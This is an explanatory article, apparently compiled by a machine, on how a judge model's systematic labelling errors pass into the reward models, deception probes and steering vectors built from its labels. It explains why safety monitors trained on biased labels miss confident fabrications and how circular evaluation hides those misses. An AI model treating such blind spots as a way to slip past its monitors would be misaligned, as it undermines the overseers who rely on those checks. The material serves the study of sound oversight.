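# How a judge model's errors pass into the probes, steering vectors and reward models built from its labels

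## Judge models and the tools built from their labels

A judge model is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that labels, scores or compares texts in place of a human. A user gives it written instructions and one or two texts, and it returns a verdict, such as that a reply is deceptive, that a summary earns 7 out of 10, or that the second answer is better than the first. Some users only want the verdicts, for instance to rank chatbots. Others collect thousands of verdicts and use them to build a derived tool. AI safety work relies on several kinds of derived tool: reward models, which guide the training of a language model; probes, which detect a property from a model's internal activity; and steering vectors, which change what a model writes while it runs.

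Judge models make mistakes, and some of those mistakes follow a pattern. A tool built from their labels learns from the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, and it is often used where neither the judge model nor a human checks its output.

### Why judge models replaced human labelers

Developers use judge models for labeling mostly because they cost less than people. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts one human preference label at about a dollar or more, and one label from a strong language model at under a cent. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured the cost for five language models of 2026. A thousand judgments cost between 31 cents (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 7.28 dollars (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and each verdict took roughly three to six seconds. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons cost between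 31 and 728 dollars, while human labelers would charge 100,000 dollars or more. A newer class of judge, which returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text, costs 2 to 20 cents per thousand judgments.

Researchers adopted judge models quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveys 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Judge models appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge model against human judgments. Yang and colleagues also used language models to do the counting, but they had people read 110 of the papers, and the people and models agreed 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge model. The count covers judges used for evaluation, not those that label training data.

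### Three routes from a label to a tool

To build a reward model, a developer takes a prompt, has a language model write two replies, *a* and *b*, and asks the judge model which is better. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its text output replaced by a single number, the score *r*. The Bradley–Terry rule, an old formula for paired comparisons, ties the scores to the labels:

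P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This penalty is 0.13 if the chosen reply leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so a label that contradicts the current scores has a large effect on them, whether or not the label is right.

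The last step trains the policy, the language model that is optimised against the reward. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards replies that scored well. When the preferences or scores come from another model, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The older version, which uses human labels, is called RLHF. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers *a* with the probability that an AI does. The review identifies how the AI's bias affects later learning as one of the key questions about the method.

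A probe needs no second language model at all once it exists. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off that list. The common logistic form is

P(property present) = σ(w·h + b)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a list of weights of the same length, and *b* an offset. Suppose someone wants a deception probe. They run a few thousand conversations through the model, record *h* for each, have a judge model mark each conversation deceptive or honest, and fit *w* and *b* until the formula reproduces the marks as closely as it can. *The cognitive companion* (2026), which describes a monitor for failing reasoning in AI agents, gives a concrete size: 2,560 activations per reading, with one probe at each of four layers. The layer that stays in use is the one with the highest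 AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Probes are attractive because the model computes its activations anyway. As *GateWatch* (2026) points out, that can make them much cheaper than sending every output to an outside language model for inspection.

Steering vectors need even less machinery, since the simplest kind involves no fitting, only averages. Take the items that the judge model labelled positive (D₊) and those it labelled negative (D₋):

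u = (mean activation over D₊) − (mean activation over D₋)

This is the difference-of-means vector. Steering means adding *u* to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered habits of reasoning such as backtracking, where a model drops one approach and tries another. They generated reasoning for 500 tasks with small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the passages that showed each habit. For each habit, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, subtracted the average over the whole dataset (a common substitute when no matched negatives exist), rescaled the result and picked the layer where it had the most effect. Adding the backtracking vector produced more backtracking on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it produced less.

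### History: RLAIF from 2022 to 2023

Training on AI preferences began at Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. RLHF at the time took tens of thousands of human labels, and new ones had to be collected whenever the objective changed. Bai and colleagues instead wrote roughly ten principles, showed a language model two replies and asked which better fitted a principle. They used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. They also warned that automating supervision might obscure how decisions get made. A year later at Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested the two methods directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, training matching policies on AI and on human labels and having human raters compare the results. Raters preferred the RLAIF policy to a baseline with neither kind of training 71% of the time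 on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the RLHF policy. In a separate rating for harmlessness, the RLAIF policy scored higher, at 88% against 76%. These human ratings are better evidence than a judge model's ratings of a policy trained on its own labels, but an overall win rate cannot show whether the AI-trained policy fails on some particular kind of reply. Lambert now calls RLAIF a default method, though he adds that companies still prize human data.

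### Random errors, systematic errors and blind spots

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". For tools built from a judge model's labels, the distinction between noise and bias matters more than the overall error rate.

Label errors are random when their probability depends only on an item's true class. For example, a judge model that sorts replies into honest and deceptive makes random errors on the deceptive ones if it labels 10% of them honest regardless of their length, confidence or any other property. The errors can still be random if the rate differs between classes, such as when the judge labels only 2% of honest replies deceptive. In symbols, P(wrong | y, z) = P(wrong | y), where *y* is the true class and *z* is any other property.

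Label errors are systematic when they are more likely for items with some property other than the one being judged. For example, a judge might mislabel 2% of hesitant-sounding deceptive replies as honest, and 30% of confident-sounding ones. Its error rate over a mix of these replies could still be 10%, so a single accuracy figure would not distinguish it from a judge that mislabels 10% at random.

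When a judge's error rate on some kind of item approaches 100%, the judge has a blind spot for that kind of item. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) documents a blind spot in the automatic pass/fail check for a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in a batch of 100 conversations, and the check detected none of them. Most of the missed defects spanned several turns, such as when the agent would not place an order that the customer had confirmed.

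Part of the cause was how the judge model's findings were recorded. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes describing a fault in the confirmation step or the shopping cart. Its scoring form had no category for such faults, and it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The pass/fail check did not use the scores. The notes would therefore make little difference to a classifier trained on the pass/fail column, which would have no examples of broken orders marked as broken.

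### Which biases judges show today

Judge biases are a common source of systematic label errors. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers twelve of them. Seven concern the surface of an answer: its length, invented citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional language and specific-looking detail. Two concern text added around the answers, either a claim that most people prefer one of them or a phrase such as "wait, let me think" inserted between the two. The other three concern the order of the answers and statements of the writer's gender or race.

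The method starts from pairs of replies that people have already ranked. For the surface biases, a language model rewrites the worse reply to carry the cue and strips it from the better one. Asked which of 0.9 and 0.11 is larger, for example, the correct reply stays plain while the wrong one opens with "Undoubtedly". The score is then

bias sensitivity = (verdicts right before the cue and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the cue)

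Zhou and colleagues ran eleven judge models that write out a verdict and seven reward models. The table gives a selection, all in percent.

| Judge | Accuracy without cues | Sensitivity, all biases | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general model) | 83.9 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 12.7 |
| o4-mini (general model) | 83.8 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
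| GPT-3.5 Turbo (general model) | 69.1 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 21.7 |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 (specialised judge) | 66.1 | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 30.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 83.0 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 83.1 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 39.3 |

The two reward models at the bottom are equally accurate on clean data, yet one is twice as easy to mislead, so accuracy is a poor guide to bias. Fine-tuning a model for judging does not help much. Prometheus, which was fine-tuned this way, changes more than two thirds of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer is worded confidently.

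Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times, but it also switched from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504. Much of its low score of 10.2% therefore looks like general inconsistency rather than bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, which is clearly a bias. When cleaning their data, Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if another judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human ranking. This removed the pairs that Gemini misjudged, so the benchmark probably understates any bias that Gemini shares with the judges under test.

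Some of these effects are weaker in newer judge models. To correct for inconsistent verdicts, Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and counted only the changes beyond what repetition alone produced. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for their 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 37 and 21 for two 2024 judges. Reactions to emotional tone and to citations had not weakened. Some of these reactions may be sound judgment, since an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, and the citations were fake.

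### Circular evaluation

Circular evaluation is testing a tool on labels from the same judge model that labeled its training data. The judge is already set up, so using it is the easiest way for a developer to get a test set.

A test that uses a judge's labels can rank a worse probe above a better one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are deceptive, and the judge marks 30 of those as honest because they sound confident. A probe that reproduces the judge's labels exactly will score 100% on the test while missing 30 of the 100 deceptive replies. A probe that classified every reply correctly would score 97%, because 30 of its correct detections would count as false alarms.

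The steering study by Venhoff and colleagues comes close to this arrangement. They name GPT-4o as the annotator for their experiments, and the steered outputs they print have the same kind of annotation as the texts used to build the vectors. They acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes marked habits that were absent or missed ones that were present, and they suggest using several models or human checks as a remedy. As a hypothetical example, if GPT-4o tended to mark any sentence beginning with "Wait" as backtracking, the backtracking vector could partly represent the word "Wait", and the test would count every extra sentence beginning with "Wait" as a success.

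People often enter the loop unintentionally. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on grading machine-written reports, notes that sharing an underlying model or a similar prompt between two stages is enough. The medical survey *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same problem within a model family, where a GPT-based judge may give high marks to clinical text containing errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise.

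### Three views and two checks

Three outcomes are plausible when a tool is built from a judge's labels. The tool may copy the judge's systematic errors, because it learns to reproduce the labels. The errors may instead average out, because a tool fitted to many labels picks up what most of them have in common and loses the exceptions. Or the tool's biases may come mainly from the model it is built on, in which case they would appear even if the labels were flawless.

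Two checks might settle the matter in a given case. The first is to compare several labelers and treat disagreement as a warning. This works only to the extent that the labelers avoid correlated errors, which are errors they make on the same items more often than chance would predict. The second is to have people label a sample, called an audit set, without seeing the judge model's labels. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) explains that those labels should be hidden because people who review a model's proposed answer tend to agree with it even when it is wrong.

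## The case that derived tools copy the judge's systematic errors

A developer builds a probe, steering vector or reward model by fitting it to a judge model's labels for a set of texts, and no step checks those labels against the truth. On the copying view, the finished tool therefore estimates the label the judge would give a text. This is also an estimate of the truth where the judge is right. If the judge is consistently wrong about some kind of text, adding more of its labels makes the tool reproduce the error more closely instead of correcting it.

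A large dataset averages out only some kinds of error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that human raters' judgment shifts under stress, though they have not measured this. Averaging over many labels weakens such shifts if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but it doesn't remove shifts that are consistently in the same direction. A judge model is an obvious candidate for consistent errors, because one model with one prompt typically writes all the labels.

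### An example: confident fabrications

Suppose a judge model labels 1,000 texts as fabricated or honest. Half contain a fabrication, such as an invented citation, and half are honest. Within each half, 250 texts have a confident tone and 250 a hesitant one. The judge labels 150 of the 250 confident fabrications as honest and makes no other mistakes, so it is 85% accurate.

| Group | Judge labels "fabricated" | Judge labels "honest" |
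|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrications | 100 | 150 |
| Hesitant fabrications | 250 | 0 |
| Confident honest texts | 0 | 250 |
| Hesitant honest texts | 0 | 250 |

A second judge also misses 150 fabrications, but 75 are confident and 75 hesitant. This judge is as accurate as the first, but its errors are random in the sense defined earlier.

These numbers are invented, but the direction of the bias is realistic. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that when one of two candidate answers was made to sound more assertive, judges under an ordinary prompt shifted towards the favoured outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points. The literature summary in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) also lists penalising expressions of uncertainty as a known judge bias. The 60% miss rate is fairly high. It is close to that of the weakest judge in the bias benchmark described earlier, where a confident tone misled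 the stronger judges far less often.

Suppose a text's activations are only two numbers. The first averages +1 for fabrications and −1 for honest texts, and the second averages +1 for confident texts and −1 for hesitant ones. The formulas below also apply to real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

### Difference-of-means vectors

Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the fabricated texts and μ₋ that of the honest ones. The vector the developer wants is v = μ₊ − μ₋, which is (2, 0) in the example. The developer has only the judge's two groups, though. Let π₁ be the share of honest texts among those labelled fabricated, and π₀ the share of fabrications among those labelled honest. If errors are random, the mislabelled texts are typical of their true class, so each group's mean is a simple mixture:

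mean of texts labelled fabricated = (1 − π₁)μ₊ + π₁μ₋

mean of texts labelled honest = π₀μ₊ + (1 − π₀)μ₋

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

u = (1 − π₁ − π₀) v

The mixture is the standard model of corrupted labels in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015). As long as π₁ and π₀ add up to less than 1, random errors shorten the vector but don't change its direction. The second judge has π₁ = 0 and π₀ = 150/650 ≈ 0.23, so its vector is (1.54, 0), and multiplying it by 1.3 restores the original.

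Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a matching result for classifiers built from class averages. If every label flips with the same probability ρ < 1/2, the classifier's weights shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ρ and its decisions stay the same. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) contains the same theorem.

Systematic errors break the assumption that mislabelled texts are typical. Let *d* be the mean activation of the missed fabrications minus the mean activation of all fabrications. Let *M* be the number missed, and N₁ and N₀ the sizes of the groups labelled fabricated and honest. For a judge whose only errors are misses,

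u = (1 − π₀) v − (M/N₁ + M/N₀) d

The new term arises because moving confident texts from the "fabricated" group to the "honest" group makes the first group more hesitant on average and the second more confident. In the example, *d* is (0, 1), purely along the tone axis, and its multiplier is 150/350 + 150/650 = 0.66. The vector is therefore (1.54, −0.66), rotated 23° from the true direction towards hesitancy. A million texts in the same proportions would give the same multiplier, so extra data does not reduce the rotation.

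Because of the rotation, a developer who subtracts this vector from the model's activations to reduce fabrications also makes the text more confident. The subtraction lowers the fabrication number by 1.54 and raises the confidence number by 0.66. If the same judge then counts the fabrications, it will overstate the improvement, because it misses 60% of confident fabrications. Even if steering removed no fabrications and only made the hesitant ones confident, the judge's count would drop from 350 to 200.

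Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, measured these geometric effects on real steering vectors. They used three small open models and six behaviours, such as power-seeking and survival instinct, with 800 training pairs for each behaviour. Replacing some of the texts with random characters shortened the vectors but hardly changed their direction. Swapping the two labels within a pair shortened them more, again with little change in direction. Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour turned the vectors towards that behaviour, and steering with them usually produced some of that behaviour. Using ten times as much data made the results less variable but did not remove the effects.

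The swapped pairs closely resemble random label errors. The replaced pairs are a harsher test than a biased judge, because they introduce texts on other subjects, while a judge only moves existing texts between groups. Anderson and colleagues also found that steering still mostly produced the intended behaviour when up to 10–20% of the data was bad. They point out that this makes a side effect easier to overlook, because the vector still appears to work.

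A steering vector can point in the wrong direction even when every label is correct, if the groups of examples used to build it are skewed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a test on ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. A vector built by subtracting the overall mean pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583, but this required correct topic annotations. To correct a vector built from a biased judge's labels, a developer would likewise have to know which property the judge's errors follow.

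Changing the extraction method may not help either. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) built vectors by contrasting a model's successes with its failures on a logic task. The failures were concentrated in one answer class, so the vectors mostly captured a preference for one answer over the other. Vectors extracted with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, had the same problem as those extracted by averaging.

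### Logistic probes and the theory of noisy labels

A logistic probe outputs a probability, and training pushes that probability towards the frequency of the judge's label. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general relation. Write η(h) for the true probability that a text with activations *h* is fabricated, ρ₁(h) for the chance that the judge misses such a text if it is fabricated, and ρ₀(h) for the chance of a false alarm if it is honest. Then

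P(judge says "fabricated" | h) = (1 − ρ₁(h)) η(h) + ρ₀(h) (1 − η(h))

With enough labels, and a form flexible enough to fit them, the probe approaches the left-hand side. The developer wanted η(h).

If errors are random, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are constants and their effect is easy to correct. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) analyzes this case. The judge's probability is then a straight-line function of the true one, so texts keep their order and only the best cutoff moves, from 50% to (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2. The second judge misses 30% of fabrications and raises no false alarms, so the right cutoff for its probe is 35%. Natarajan and colleagues proved that a suitably weighted logistic regression tolerates such errors. On synthetic data, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong.

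Random errors are also harmless to comparisons between probes. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues showed in their 2015 paper that

AUC on the judge's labels = (1 − π₁ − π₀) × true AUC + (π₁ + π₀)/2

The probe that scores higher on the noisy labels therefore also scores higher on the true labels. This is a considerable concession to people who do not worry about label errors, because it holds even when the evaluation is circular.

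The random case has a known exception. Van Rooyen and colleagues discuss a dataset that Long and Servedio designed to be difficult. On it, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss does no better than guessing once any share of the labels flips at random. The failure disappears if the classifier has an offset, as most probes do. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, also protects against it. This exception is probably a minor concern for ordinary probes.

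Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because no single cutoff corrects them. The first judge misses 60% of confident fabrications and no hesitant ones. The correct cutoff is 20% for clearly confident texts and 50% for clearly hesitant ones. To use two cutoffs, the developer would have to know that tone affects the judge's miss rate, and by how much.

Suppose noise makes both numbers in the activations vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. A text at the centre of the confident fabrications then has an 88% probability of being fabricated, but the judge has only a 42% probability of calling it fabricated. For a text at the centre of the hesitant fabrications, these probabilities are 88% and 82%. A probe that reproduced the judge's probabilities and used the usual 50% cutoff would therefore pass a typical confident fabrication as honest. Under the second judge, both kinds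 would get a probability of 62%.

Theorems in the 2016 paper by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan give conditions under which a tool need not copy the judge's errors. One condition is that ρ₁(h) + ρ₀(h) is below 1 for every text. A blind spot can violate this condition, and copying then becomes severe. If the judge misses every confident fabrication, it gives a confident text the same label whether or not the text is fabricated. Those labels contain no information about the difference, so any ability to detect confident fabrications has to come from another source.

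The other result supports the opposing view. Suppose the judge's error rate varies from text to text but is always below 50%, and is the same for fabricated and honest texts with the same activations. The best classifier at a 50% cutoff is then the same for the judge's labels as for true labels, even though the errors are systematic. For example, a judge that misses 40% of confident fabrications still labels most of them correctly, and a flexible enough probe can learn the majority label.

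This protection holds only at the 50% cutoff. To flag every text with more than a 10% chance of being fabricated, a user has to set the cutoff on the judge's probabilities at 34% if the judge errs 30% of the time, and at 10% if it makes no errors. Safety monitors often look for rare events, so there is good reason to use other cutoffs.

### Reward models

Training a reward model is also a form of logistic regression, applied to the difference between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the resulting score as representing whatever aspects of a response the labeler uses. This follows directly from the Bradley–Terry rule. Suppose that the judge's preferences depend on quality *q*, plus β times a style score *s*:

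P(judge prefers a to b) = σ(q(a) − q(b) + β(s(a) − s(b)))

The training penalty is lowest when the reward model's probabilities match these for every pair. That requires r(a) − r(b) to equal the expression inside the brackets, so

r = q + βs + constant

For example, let β be 0.5 and let *s* be 1 for a confident reply and 0 for a hesitant one. A correct but hesitant reply has quality 1.3, and a flawed but confident one has quality 1.0. The reward model scores them 1.3 and 1.5, so the flawed reply ranks higher even though the reward model has fitted its data perfectly. *ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on correcting biased AI feedback, uses the same structure for its simulated teacher, whose reward is the true reward plus an adjustable amount of an unrelated direction.

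Random flips have a milder effect. If a share ρ of the labels flips, a preference probability P becomes (1 − 2ρ)P + ρ, which is closer to 50% but on the same side of it, so the better reply in each pair is still more likely to win. At ρ = 0.2, a gap of 2 points between two replies looks like a gap of 0.99, and a gap of 4 looks like 1.32. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, so no set of scores reproduces all the probabilities exactly.

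Experiments on random errors agree with this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B after randomising different shares of the preference labels. Accuracy on the RewardBench test was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half, and 53%, about chance, with all of them. Consistent miscalibration of the ratings made almost no difference. A consistent error can therefore be harmless, presumably because a shift unrelated to the replies' properties gives the reward model no false cue to learn. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar result at a larger scale. Noise altered 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend kept its shape, although the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons.

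Judges commonly favour the first answer they see. Developers can turn this systematic error into a random one by shuffling the order, so that the errors no longer follow any property of the answers themselves. Even the strongest judges need this precaution. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the answers. Shuffling doesn't remove biases towards a particular tone or length, because an answer keeps its tone and length wherever it is placed.

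For such properties, the evidence from real reward models partly supports the copying view. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. They examined 2,500 training examples and treated their labels as human labels. When only one of two replies used a list or similar structure, that reply was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also makes the point that the surface cues a reward model learns from Skywork predict the chosen reply. A reward model that ignored these cues would fit the labels less well.

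Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the labels. They trained the reward models further on added pairs in which the chosen reply was labelled better than a version of the rejected one rewritten to be, for example, longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon. The models' disagreement with the majority of human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and the humans favoured the rewritten replies fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, so the labels evidently control part of the bias.

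Copying does not fully explain the reward models' bias. Across the five features tested, the models' preferences correlated with the feature at +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human raters shown the same replies. Jargon had only a slight advantage in the training labels, yet the models disagreed with people about it more than half the time. A model that only copied the labels should have had a weaker preference for jargon. Either training amplified the slight preference in the labels or the underlying models already favoured jargon, and these explanations call for different remedies.

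### What a probe built from the example misses

The worked example also shows how much the judge's errors harm a monitor. The simplest probe projects each text's activations onto the difference-of-means vector and flags the text if the projection falls beyond the midpoint between the judge's two groups. The noise is the same as before (a standard deviation of 1 on each number), so we can calculate the probe's error rates from the normal distribution. The table compares judges with different miss rates on confident fabrications, including the second judge, whose misses are spread evenly.

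| Fabrications the judge misses | Vector | Rotation | Probe misses, confident | Probe misses, hesitant | False alarms, hesitant honest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.00, 0) | 0° | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% of confident ones | (1.94, −0.06) | 2° | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| 30% of both kinds | (1.54, 0) | 0° | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| 60% of confident ones | (1.54, −0.66) | 23° | 39% | 14% | 22% |
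| All confident ones | (1.33, −1.33) | 45° | 68% | 17% | 32% |

The third and fourth judges are equally accurate, but the fourth produces a probe that misses confident fabrications almost three times as often as hesitant ones. That probe also flags 22% of hesitant honest texts, compared with 6% of confident ones. In the last row, confident fabrications and hesitant honest texts get the same average score, so the probe cannot separate them. A 6% bias does almost no damage. Copied errors are therefore a serious concern when the judge has large biases or blind spots, but much less so when its errors lean only slightly in one direction.

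Testing the probe in the fourth row on the judge's own labels gives a miss rate of 21.5%, but the true rate is 26.8%. The measured rate is too low because the test leaves out the 150 fabrications that the judge labelled honest, which are the kind the probe misses most.

The test also ranks probes wrongly, as in the earlier example of circular evaluation. For groups with normally distributed activations, Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the AUC of any linear probe. With noise of standard deviation 1, it simplifies to

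AUC = Φ(w·Δ / (√2 |w|))

where *w* is the probe's direction, Δ is the difference between the centres of the two groups, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying this to each pair of groups and averaging gives the judge-trained probe a true AUC of 0.89, while a probe pointing in the correct direction gets 0.92. On the judge's labels, the figures are 0.85 and 0.82, which puts the worse probe first.

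The distortion is sometimes smaller. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports on probes trained and tested on the same stored labels, some of which wrongly marked correct answers as incorrect. Correcting the labels lowered one miss rate from 79.7% to 77.9%, and no other reported figure changed by more. This result covers only one set of probes, and the wrong labels may have been few or unrelated to anything the probes could detect.

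Even in the example, the probe does not copy its judge perfectly. The judge missed 60% of the confident fabrications and the probe misses 39%, so the probe flags about 91 of the 150 fabrications that the judge had labelled honest. The vector still points mainly along the fabrication axis, and most of those 150 texts lie far enough along it to cross the threshold. But the probe also wrongly flags about 14% of honest texts, while the judge flagged none. The 91 fabrications that the probe catches are evidence for the opposing view, that labelling errors cancel out.

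## The case that labeling errors wash out

Some people expect labeling errors to wash out, so that a tool ends up more accurate than its judge. They give three reasons. First, individual mistakes are noise, which averages out over thousands of labels. Second, any pattern in the mistakes is usually too intricate for a tool with few parameters to reproduce. Third, the language model whose activations the tool reads already represents the true property, so the tool learns that property instead of the judge's flawed version of it. Each reason depends on a condition that judge models do not always meet.

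### How much data averaging takes

Since random errors only shorten a difference-of-means vector, more labels can make up for them. If a share ρ of the labels flips in two classes of equal size, the vector shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, while the sampling noise stays about the same and falls with the square root of the number of labels. To reach the same precision as before, a developer therefore needs

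labels needed = labels needed without errors / (1 − 2ρ)²

If a judge's errors are random, matching the results of correct labels takes 2.8 times as many labels at an error rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. Judge models are cheap enough that even 25 times as many may be affordable.

Large error rates can do little harm. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort questions by type. Accuracy was 93.5% when 20% of the labels were randomly replaced with other types, and 92.3% when 40% were. The paper also tested asymmetric errors, where mislabeled items of one type usually all get the same wrong label. Accuracy was then 94.2% when 20% of the labels were wrong, but only 72.8% when 40% were.

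Both patterns count as random errors, so the difference probably comes from the margin between the correct label and the most common wrong one. With six question types and 40% symmetric errors, 60% of the items in each class keep the correct label and each wrong label gets 8%. If all the errors go to one wrong label, the split is 60 to 40, which makes the correct label much harder to identify from a finite dataset. A training method designed for noisy labels brought the accuracy back to 91.6%.

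Averaging works only when the errors are unrelated to anything else in the text. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a regression model, that briefly training a base model on biased labels does not give a consistent estimator, one that converges on the truth as the data grows. Mixing in a second biased source generally doesn't help either.

### Errors that a simple tool cannot fit

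The second step can rescue a tool from systematic errors too. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of it for linear tools. Write the judge's label as the truth *f* plus an error *e*. A linear tool can produce only some functions of the activations, so split *f* and *e* each into a part within the tool's reach and a part outside it, at right angles to the first. A least-squares fit to unlimited labels gives the tool the parts within reach and discards the rest. The mean squared errors are then

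judge's error = |e within reach|² + |e outside|²

tool's error = |e within reach|² + |f outside|²

The tool is more accurate than its judge if it leaves out more of the judge's error than of the truth. Suppose the judge's error is 0.10 and the tool cannot represent 0.02 of the truth. If the tool can represent 0.03 of the judge's error, its own error is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, half the judge's. If it can represent 0.09, its error is 0.11, which is larger than the judge's.

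We can't tell from the labels whether a tool's error is smaller or larger than the judge's. Li and Cai construct a judge and a tool whose outputs are compatible with two different truths. The tool's error is 3 units lower than the judge's under one truth and 1 unit higher under the other.

If a judge sometimes misreads a date or loses track of who said what, a linear probe trained on its labels probably has no input that matches the mistake. The probe can easily learn a preference for long answers, though, because one weight is enough to express it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a direction for answer length in the activations of the judge models they studied, and removing it took their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Many of the known judge biases involve length, tone or formatting, which are among the simplest properties of a text, so a probe's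 small number of parameters gives the least protection against these biases.

Developers can also use regularisation and early stopping to limit what a tool fits. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for a student that beats its teacher: greater capacity, heavier or different regularisation, or training that stops before the student learns the teacher's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for ridge regression that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularisation. But early stopping only helps if the student learns the truth before the errors, and it may well learn a preference for length or confidence first.

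### Properties the model already represents

The third step has good experimental support. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted quality judgments from language models without any labels. They gave a model two texts and a statement that one was better, naming the first text in one version of the prompt and the second in the other. They subtracted one version's activations from the other's, which cancels most of what the two prompts share. After centring the data, they used the direction in which these differences varied most as a probe.

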